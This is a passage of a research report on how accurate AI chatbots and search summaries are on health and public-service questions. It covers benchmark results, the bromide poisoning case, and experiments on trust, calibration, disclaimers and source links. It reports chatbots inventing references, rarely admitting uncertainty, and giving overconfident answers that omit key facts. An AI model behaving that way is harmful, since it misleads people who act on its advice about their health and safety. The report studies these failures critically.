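All this takes more work than blocking two phrases, and the answer would be less convenient for some people who only want a rough range. I think that is reasonable where a wrong answer can delay treatment. It would be harder to justify for every health search, and many of those already produce a summary. Ahrefs, a search-data company, found summaries on 44 percent of the medical searches it analyzed. eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* cites BrightEdge data that put the figure at 89 percent of healthcare keywords in December 2025. The two companies presumably track different searches.

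### Health summaries later in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a retest of the liver searches since Gizmodo's check in January, so it isn't clear whether rewording them still returns a bare range. Outsiders would struggle to find out how many people such an answer has harmed. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no way to report it.

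Staff at Mind, a British mental health charity, later set aside 20 minutes to test the summaries with searches that people with mental health problems tend to make. Within two minutes, they had found one summary that described starvation as healthy and another that described a staff member's imagined stalker as real, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health*. Mind's staff chose the searches and didn't count the good answers, so their test shows that such errors were easy to find but not how common they are.

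Google launched the summaries in France on July 22. In October, *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google* (Mendès France, 2026) reported that 24 out of 24 summaries recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne, a doctor who had lost his post as head of a hospital department in 2020. None mentioned this or gave any other warning. Here the missing context was about the source rather than the reader. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a broader audit, which found that one claim in nine lacked support in the cited pages, but checking claims against those pages would not have exposed the liver problem.

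In August, Google began automatically expanding some of the summaries, which pushes the ordinary results further down the page, according to Schwartz's *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (2026). In October, the "AI Overview" label was missing from some summaries on desktop computers, Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (2026). Without the label, readers have less reason to suspect that a program wrote the text without any information about them.

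Some newer products could supply the missing facts from a person's records. In January OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records, and Anthropic announced that its chatbot Claude could explain patients' laboratory results. Google's Health app was preparing to test a feature for explaining test results in August, according to Ubergizmo's *Google Health Tests Visual Infographics For Medical Results* (2026). An assistant with access to the laboratory's report can use the range printed on it. But access to personal data doesn't guarantee a safe answer. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found safety gaps in 17 percent of the summaries from Google's personal health agent, though the agent did better than ordinary Gemini.

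In Britain, 115 health organisations asked the government on November 2 to lead work on safety standards for AI health information, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*. Liver UK (2026), which signed the request, says there are still "no consistent safeguards" to ensure that answers come from reliable sources. The charities also have an interest of their own, because most of those the forum surveyed have lost website visitors since the AI summaries arrived.

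They ask for guidance on high-risk topics where assistants should send people to trusted information and support, so the remedy would depend on the topic. They also want assistants to prioritise the National Health Service and accredited British sources. That should reduce mistakes over units and national guidelines, but a normal range from an excellent British hospital can still be wrong for a particular patient.

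## Tests of chatbots against official health guidance

The Guardian's liver searches and Mind's 20-minute trial showed that bad health answers are easy to find, but not how common they are. To estimate the frequency, researchers ask several models a fixed list of questions and compare the answers with official guidance or expert opinion. The scores depend a good deal on how the questions are asked and what counts as a mistake.

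### 8,090 questions from British health guidance

The UK Health Security Agency, the government body that deals with infectious diseases and environmental hazards, built a test called PubHealthBench, which Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Healthy LLMs?* They used a language model to write 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 official documents. Each question has one right answer and six wrong ones. Experts checked 800 of them and judged about 5.5 percent invalid, usually because a "wrong" option was just as good as the right one, so the best possible score is about 97 percent.

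GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, scored 92.5 percent. Five people who weren't public health specialists scored 88 percent. They could use a search engine but not AI, and the team encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each question.

The team then asked 760 of the questions again without showing the answer options, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. No model scored above 74 percent.

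| Model | Multiple choice | Free answers | Free answers on guidance for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 59% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% | 38% |

Random guessing explains very little of the drop. A model that can correctly answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among seven options for the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 7. GPT-4.5 scored 93 percent, which implies a *k* of about 92 percent, so guessing added only about one point.

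The options probably help more by triggering recall. A model given a list that includes "12 weeks" may identify it as the official figure, but without the list it has to produce the number itself.

The marking was also strict. An automated judge failed any answer that left out a key detail or added one that wasn't in the official passages it was given, so a true, harmless extra sentence could make a correct answer fail. However, Harris and colleagues consider omissions and contradictions the main problem, and some of the errors are serious. When asked how long a care home should keep watching for new cases after a scabies outbreak, o1 answered four weeks instead of the twelve in the guidance. Staff who followed that answer could stop looking while the mites were still spreading. In another answer, o1 recommended leaving 12 months between two meningitis vaccines that can be given at any interval.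 Both errors count the same in the score as a harmless extra sentence.

The test also counts a refusal as an error. GPT-4o correctly answered 92 percent of the multiple-choice questions it attempted, but the published figures imply that it refused about 12 percent of the questions, which lowered its score to 81 percent. A blind guess scores a seventh of a point on average and a refusal scores nothing, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model not to refuse.

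Most models scored slightly lower on chemicals and toxicology, the topic closest to contaminated water, than they did overall. GPT-4o Mini scored 80.1 percent on this topic, compared with 83.5 percent overall. GPT-4.5 scored 91.1 percent, and the gap from its overall score was small enough to be chance. Its weakest topic was radiation (89.9 percent) and its best was climate and health (97.4 percent). All of these scores are from multiple-choice questions, and there is no separate score for drinking water.

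### Public services, claim by claim

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, a study for the British non-profit Open Data Institute, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) scored answers in finer detail. They used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website. The questions cover benefits, taxes, immigration, health and many other topics. The team tested 11 models on 7,355 of the questions, except the ChatGPT models, which they tested on 500.

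Software split each answer into separate claims and checked each claim against the expected answer. Precision here is the share of claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the expected answer has 4 facts and a chatbot makes 6 claims, of which 3 are supported. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75, and the score combines them:

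2 × 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6

Average scores ranged from 0.745 for Kimi K2 to 0.873 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These averages include a long tail of bad answers. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored at least 0.956, but its average was only 0.810. The worse half must therefore have averaged between 0.62 and 0.66, and someone asking a single question cannot tell which half the answer came from.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* lists errors including one in which Llama 3.1 8B wrongly told a user that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Anyone who believed this could have spent money on an unnecessary court case.

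A high score doesn't guarantee that an answer included the facts that matter for safety, because recall counts supported claims rather than the number of different facts they cover. An answer that states one of the four facts four times in different words gets 4 out of 4 on both measures, even though it omits the other three. The results suggest that something like this happened. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than gov.uk. If the expected answer had 12 facts (an invented but plausible number), Haiku's had 29 claims, and a score of 0.873 requires at least 22 of them to count as supported. Twelve facts can support 22 claims only if some claims overlap or the checker, a small model, wrongly counted some as supported.

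Without sample answers to copy, the models declined between 0 and 1.4 percent of the questions. The refusal-detection software wrongly flagged about 1 in 150 ordinary answers, so the true rate could be zero for every model except Kimi K2. Declining so rarely is not a fault in itself, because gov.uk had an answer to every question. But the models also kept answering when they were wrong, and the test included no questions that they should have declined.

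Majithia and colleagues call the link between length and accuracy "indeterminate". On average, the models' answers made between 5 and 17 more claims than the official ones. When the team showed the models three sample answers, six gave shorter answers, and five of those scored lower, while the other five gave longer answers, and four of those scored higher. Most of the changes were small, and the scoring may partly explain them, since a longer answer has more chances to include supported claims. Longer answers don't necessarily serve people better, because someone with a question about their tap water needs a key fact quickly, and Computer Weekly reports that long answers often buried the key facts.

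### Yes-or-no questions and open ones

In a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead people towards ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional advice. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, and a fifth were highly problematic.

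Some questions were closed, often with one correct answer, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" Others were open, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" The published percentages imply 125 of each, which gives this breakdown:

| Rating | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 51 | 75 |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 | 41 |
| Highly problematic | 40 | 9 |

Open questions produced more than four times as many highly problematic answers as closed ones. One likely reason is that open questions call for lists, and each item is another chance for error. If each item independently had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of being harmful, a list of eight would contain at least one harmful item about 34 percent of the time. Scores in PubHealthBench were also lower for free answers than for multiple-choice ones, which is consistent with this.

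Even a yes-or-no question about tap water can be risky for a chatbot to answer. The answer to "Is my tap water safe?" depends on the pipes, the day and the person drinking, and the question mentions none of these. Whether 5G causes cancer, by contrast, has the same answer for everyone, and a model can learn it from many web pages.

The chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternatives to chemotherapy. Both refusals came from Meta AI. Tiller calls them responsible in *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, but says it was "unbelievably infrequent" for a chatbot to admit that it didn't know or to challenge the question.

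The team chose topics full of misinformation and worded the questions to push the models towards bad advice, so the figure of one half is not an error rate for chatbots in general. One question, "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?", assumes that the benefits exist. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, writes in ScienceAlert that more neutral wording would probably have produced fewer errors, though he adds that most real health questions aren't carefully worded either. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues, using questions from patients, rated between 22 and 43 percent of answers as problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5 and 13 percent as unsafe. The two studies define a problematic answer differently, so their numbers aren't strictly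 comparable, but they suggest that the adversarial wording doesn't account for all of the errors.

The models were also old. Tiller's team tested them in February 2025, 14 months before the paper came out, and *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from 2022.

### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

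*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) separately measured two ways an answer can do harm, by recommending the wrong thing or by leaving out the right one. The study used 100 cases based on written questions that general doctors sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 counted as a severe error of commission, and failing to recommend one rated 9 counted as a severe error of omission.

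Researchers tested 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical sources. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

The split is partly a product of the method. The automated marking often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned follow-up and counselling, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. A short answer will also miss items on a long list however good it is. But a second test found the same imbalance. In *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by commission, and Anthropic's Opus scored 0.79 and 0.16. (Opus also did the marking, so its own result, the lowest omission score of the six models, deserves some suspicion.)

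For a boil-water notice, the equivalent would be "Boil tap water for one minute before drinking it." That sentence contains nothing false, so a fact-checker who looked only for errors would pass it, but someone with a filter jug could still wrongly assume that filtered water doesn't need boiling.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that recommending nothing would lead to potentially severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than with any model they tested, so declining to answer isn't automatically safe. It usually does less harm when the question is about tap water, since the person can phone the utility or drink bottled water in the meantime. But an assistant that declines without giving a number to phone may leave people worse off than an imperfect answer would.

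### Did the researchers test the right product?

Companies often reply to such results that the researchers tested the wrong thing. A recent example involves Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. In February 2026 it began asking chatbots about claims circulating online, just before publishing its own articles on them. It counted 39 major errors in five months. Most concerned fake or mislabelled images, and none concerned water. Full Fact reached the models through developer access, which is meant for software, rather than through the apps and websites that people use.

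Google responded that the Gemini models in the test were "out-of-date" and that most people don't use AI through developer access. It said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI also said that the test did not reflect the typical ChatGPT experience. It added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images, which seems a fair complaint about a test of image recognition.

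Full Fact responds that it sampled three Gemini models because outsiders can't tell which version people are using. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from Google's newest generation at the time and also made errors. Google's retest is weak evidence because it came after Full Fact had contacted the company. Full Fact had already seen chatbots correct their answers by citing its articles once these were online, so the website may have debunked the claims only because somebody else had done so first.

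The criticism that studies tested old models applies to Tiller's study and PubHealthBench. It applies less to the Open Data Institute's test, which included ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In that test, ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 0.810, slightly higher than the much older ChatGPT 4o at 0.786.

Testing through developer access also differs from using a live product. The PubHealthBench team switched off web search, while a live product may look up the current guidance. But live products don't always do better. Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into several clinical AI products by hand, and the product scored lower wherever they could compare the results with developer access. They ran the two tests on slightly different dates, which may account for some of the difference. People also encountered the false tsunami cancellation and the liver test ranges in live products.

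Testers can use the public version of a chatbot. In late 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools, including Google's AI Overviews, 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. Its *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes the test. TechRound lists the scores, which ranged from 71 percent for Perplexity to 55 percent for Meta AI, with ChatGPT at 64 percent. The scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so ChatGPT's score doesn't mean that 36 percent of its answers were wrong.

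The objection is a good reason not to quote an old error rate as current, but it doesn't justify dismissing the pattern of missing facts and very few refusals, which also appears in tests of later models. The companies could settle much of the argument by running the same questions on their live products and publishing the answers, preferably before they learn which questions their products got wrong.

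### Results from the second half of 2026

The more recent tests are mostly small, and each covers one narrow subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an inaccurate or misleading statement in 4 of 11 answers. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none, and no answer was potentially harmful. However, a chatbot with no errors in 11 answers could still have a true error rate of up to about 24 percent.

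Chatbots seem to do worse on nutrition. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study published in August, collected 290 answers on vegetarian and vegan diets from five public chatbots. All five gave some potentially harmful content. Such advice can have serious consequences for vulnerable people, even though the subject seems harmless.

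Chatbots still invent references. In the rosacea study, between 18 and 50 percent of ChatGPT 5.2's references did not exist, depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions.

These results also go out of date quickly. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, another August study, warns that its findings apply to a specific period and should not be used as a permanent ranking.

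### No answer key for a kitchen tap

KSAT's *Should you ask AI health questions?* (2024) describes a 2024 test in which the American magazine Consumer Reports asked five chatbots about health and safety. One question was how to filter PFAS from tap water. The magazine's experts recommend a filter system certified to the NSF/ANSI 53 standard, according to FOX6's *Should you ask AI about your health?* On another question, about carbon monoxide alarms, Gemini was nearly right but suggested putting one inside an attached garage, where the temperature can damage the battery or sensor.

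The filter question is useful, but its answer is the same in every town, so a chatbot can get it right without information on whether the user's water contains PFAS.

These tests compare answers with a fixed key, so none of them measures whether an assistant gives the right answer about a particular tap on a particular day. PubHealthBench uses guidance as it stood on January 8, 2025, and Majithia and colleagues expect their key to go out of date almost immediately. A key for tap water would have to vary by address and sometimes by hour. In Mountain View, for example, the right answer on May 6, 2026 differed between homes that had been under the same notice. A model could answer all 8,090 British questions correctly and still be unable to tell which of those homes had to boil their water.

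Models also do badly when details are missing. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a study in which 21 models had to diagnose patients. Given only basic facts, such as a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain, they failed about 80 percent of the time, but they did well once they had fuller information. A question about tap water with no other details gives an assistant even less information than those basic facts.

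## How people act on confident answers: a bromide poisoning and experiments on trust

A chatbot's wrong answer harms people only if they act on it, and scoring the text against official guidance doesn't measure whether they do. Some readers ignore the answer or check it, but others over-trust the chatbot, meaning they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. One hospital case of bromide poisoning shows how serious the consequences can be.

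### Three months on sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him against his will.

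When he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down the sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Bromide was once common in sedatives. Too much of it causes bromism, whose symptoms include paranoia and hallucinations. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, over 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

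The bromide also distorted the man's chloride result. The usual test registers large amounts of bromide as chloride, so his chloride level appeared far too high even though he had stopped eating chloride. The reading didn't fit his other results, and his doctors worked out why with help from poison control specialists.

What ChatGPT told him is much less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4. The man remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors think this was probably about some other use, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been correct, and the mistake was to apply it to food. The visitor to Muizenberg makes the same kind of mistake by applying an answer about the sea to tap water.

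The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer also included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. He may never have mentioned food, or he may have ignored a warning. He also had the plan before he used the chatbot, so he might have found bromide some other way.

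OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Under those terms, users should not rely on its output as a sole source, and its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Someone who wants to replace the salt in his kitchen probably wouldn't think of that as treatment. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that the company said in 2025 it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

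Newer chatbots seem to handle this question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) asked four of them the question in October. None repeated the bromide error, but Illingworth criticized what the answers left out.

### 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios

A single poisoning can't show how often people misuse such answers. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised University of Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, calls it the largest user study so far of chatbots giving medical advice to the public. The subject has practical importance because health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as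 a doctor replacement*.

Bean and colleagues gave each of 1,298 British adults a scenario about a medical condition, such as a common cold or gallstones. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

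| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either task.

In the transcripts, many people described only some of their symptoms, at least at first. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations. So the rate at which relevant conditions were identified had dropped by close to 30 percentage points by the time the model answered, and it dropped by about as much again between the answer and the person's decision. The models often listed several possibilities, and people didn't know which one to pick.

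Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* points out that neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how badly people would do. The three Oxford models are now old. A newer model might recover part of the first loss by asking about missing symptoms, but even recent models seldom ask.

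The second loss would remain. A water assistant could accurately reply that the tap water is probably fine unless the house has lead pipes, a notice is in force or a baby will drink it, but the reader would still have to work out whether any of these applies.

### Judging answers that one can't check

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise a poor medical answer. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56 percent as high accuracy and 44 percent as low.

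In the first of three experiments, about 100 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50 to 53 percent of the time, no better than chance, and they felt about as confident when wrong as when right.

Another group of about 100 judged the answers without being told the source:

| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
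|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' answers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison between the two kinds of AI answer is more worrying. Suppose someone reads a random answer from the original 150 and finds it valid. The chance that it is a low-accuracy one is

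(0.44 × 0.87) ÷ (0.44 × 0.87 + 0.56 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

Before anyone read it, the chance was 0.44. A reader's approval therefore carried almost no information about whether the answer was good.

However, an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it correct, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also appear to have known that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The participants may therefore have been less gullible than the paper's title suggests.

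Participants were also imagining someone else's problem. A person with a real symptom might read more carefully, or might accept any reassurance. Participants also found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' replies on HealthTap, which could be terse or garbled, so they were partly rewarding clear writing.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. If an assistant gives a hundred answers that sound 80 percent certain and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

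*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so when it chooses between options A to D, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as a measure of its confidence. Users normally don't see this number. Across the main experiments, 301 people read models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

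To measure calibration, the team sorted answers into groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose that people feel 90 percent sure of 60 answers, of which 60 percent are right, and 60 percent sure of another 40, of which half are right. The calibration error is

0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.22

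People's estimates of the models' reliability were much less accurate than the models' own, and on the exam questions this was mostly because people were too confident in the answers. The models' explanations did not convey all the information the models had about their reliability. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) also concluded, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

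The size of the overconfidence partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Even someone with sound judgement would overestimate the models' accuracy on this set if they were used to chatbots doing better.

A second measure, whose result is harder to dismiss, is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 percent, while people's confidence scored only 59 to 60 percent.

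Water safety needs both measures. In the earlier example, where 20 of 10,000 households are under a boil-water notice, an assistant that gave every household a 99.8 percent chance of not being under one would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't distinguish the 20 from the rest.

Length also misled people. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each participant saw a mix of three versions across the questions. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Companies still have an incentive to provide long explanations, since people tend to prefer detailed answers and developers train models on people's preferences.

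### Voice assistants in 2018

Concern about people acting on automated health advice predates ChatGPT. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, gave 54 people medical problems to solve with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Participants asked questions in their own words, then told the researchers what they would do.

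Participants never reached a decision in 226 of 394 tasks. An internist and a pharmacist judged that, of the 168 decisions they reached, 49 (29 percent) could cause harm and 27 (16 percent) could cause death. These are 12.4 and 6.9 percent of all tasks. The larger percentages are often quoted without the explanation that they cover only tasks that ended in a decision, and even the team's follow-up paper describes them as shares of all queries.

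The published percentages imply this breakdown:

| Assistant | Tasks | Decisions reached | Potentially harmful | Harmful share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 27% |

Alexa looks safest mainly because it rarely gave people anything to act on. Siri led to the most harmful decisions, and participants also trusted it most, with a median rating of 6 out of 7. Several said they trusted it because it showed them links and let them see that it had understood the question.

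One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10pm, and the participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until then.

The team wrote the problems so that missing one fact could be dangerous, and the harm ratings assumed the worst case, so the 29 percent does not measure how often harm occurs in everyday use. The causes of the errors are more useful today than that figure. The team analysed 44 harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone for 13, the user alone for 20 and both for 11. In some cases, the user began with a complete question, got no useful answer, dropped details until the assistant responded, and then acted on the answer to the simpler question.

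Speech recognition and language models are much better now than they were then. By 2021, studies of voice assistants had found wrong health information between 8 and 86 percent of the time, a range so wide that no single figure means much. The Oxford participants still left out important details, even though they were typing to far more capable systems.

### Disclaimers and repeating the question

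Companies and public bodies often add a disclaimer to an assistant's answers. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) tested whether this works. Each of 32 people read four set questions aloud to simulated assistants, which a researcher secretly controlled. Every answer was harmful advice taken from the 2018 study. Half ended with a reminder that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

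The disclaimer clearly increased how often people chose to contact a health professional, from 4 of 64 trials without it to 19 of 64 with it. But across all conditions people accepted the harmful advice in 54 of 128 trials, and the team reports that the disclaimer had no significant effect on how often they did so. Some of those who chose to contact a professional might otherwise have looked for more information themselves.

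In interviews, some participants valued the reminder, while others thought the company was only protecting itself. Some expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. A single session can't show whether that would happen, and someone who uses an assistant daily would hear the same sentence hundreds of times a year.

The team also had the assistants repeat each question before answering, either correctly or in a garbled form. After a garbled version, people followed the harmful advice in 21 of 64 trials. After a correct one, they followed it in 33. (The published p-value of 0.04 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the effect is uncertain.)

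This complicates the advice to repeat the purpose and place in every answer about water. Repeating them helps people notice when the assistant has misread the question, but it may also make an answer based on wrong data more convincing. "You asked about drinking water at 12 Elm Street. There is no notice" sounds as if someone has checked the address, even if the assistant searched a list from last week. I would still have the assistant repeat the question, but with the date of the data beside it.

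*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested four options with 52 people: no disclaimer, one in small text at the end, one in bold text at the end, and a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Their average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for bold text and 3.12 for no disclaimer. People can't have been influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, so the question didn't measure what it was meant to. In the comments, some participants took a warning about possible mistakes as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

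### Links to sources

Links should help, because readers can check the original page. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of links in an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, including how often adults need vaccines, and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw the same information labelled as ordinary search results, and on average they trusted it more.

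Adding links raised trust in the AI answers, and did so just as much when the links were broken, invented or irrelevant. A developer who wanted only to make an assistant seem trustworthy could therefore add links without checking them.

The experiment measured how people felt about an answer and whether they would share it. Someone who opened a broken link would presumably trust the answer less, but people who trusted the AI results more also spent less time evaluating them. Opening the page isn't always enough to catch a mistake, because a mother who follows a link to her city's notice from May will see a genuine official all-clear and has to notice the date herself.

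### Expressing uncertainty, and the cost of too much

Wording that matches the evidence has better support. Steyvers and colleagues had models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers selected only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is partly a simulation, because no new group of participants was given only matched answers.

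But people's own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They knew the model might be wrong but didn't know the right answer. They kept the model's answer in 82 percent of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. A warning is of little use to someone with no better option. People usually have an alternative to tap water, such as bottled water, and an uncertain answer should include it.

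Showing uncertainty can also make people distrust a correct answer. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers to show where the model was confident (green) or unsure (orange). Both versions of the colouring lowered trust. But no group saw only green, so the experiment doesn't show that a plain statement of high confidence would also lower trust.

Experience with errors can have a similar effect. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said false answers had not changed their trust in language models, while 31 percent described a significant loss of trust. One wrote that, after seeing an example, "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." That person might well ignore a chatbot's correct warning about contaminated water.

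The earlier example, in which an assistant warns 18 of the 20 households under a boil-water notice and misses two, gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose its developer adds "this may be inaccurate" to every answer. At best, both missed households become suspicious and check with the utility. But if those words lead more than two of the 18 warned households to ignore the warning and drink unboiled water, the disclaimer does more harm than good.

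So a developer shouldn't make an assistant hedge every answer equally. If the assistant finds no notice, it should say so and add that the city doesn't publish all of them, because the search may have missed one. If the utility's website lists a notice for the user's street, the assistant should tell them to boil the water, without a general remark about AI making mistakes. After that instruction, it could add that the utility is acting as a precaution.

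### No experiments on water

None of these experiments included questions about drinking water, and nobody appears to have published one that measures what people do after an assistant tells them their tap water is safe. The trial of WASHtsApp in Uganda comes closest, but it measured whether people liked the chatbot, not whether they would catch its mistakes.

The medical results may not carry over exactly to water. Advice about water is easier to check than a diagnosis, and taking precautions for a day or two is little trouble. On the other hand, most medical answers involve doing something new, which might make people pause. People told that their water is safe can keep drinking from the tap as before, so they may have less reason to question the answer.

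A fairly cheap experiment could test how the wording of an answer affects what people do. Researchers could show parents either "Your water is safe" or "The city's website listed no notice for your street at 9.15am", and ask what they would use to mix a baby's formula. Some of the parents should live on a street where the answer is wrong, with the utility's real notice one click away, so that the researchers can count how many find it.

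## Assistants run by public bodies: New York City, Arizona and Covington Water District

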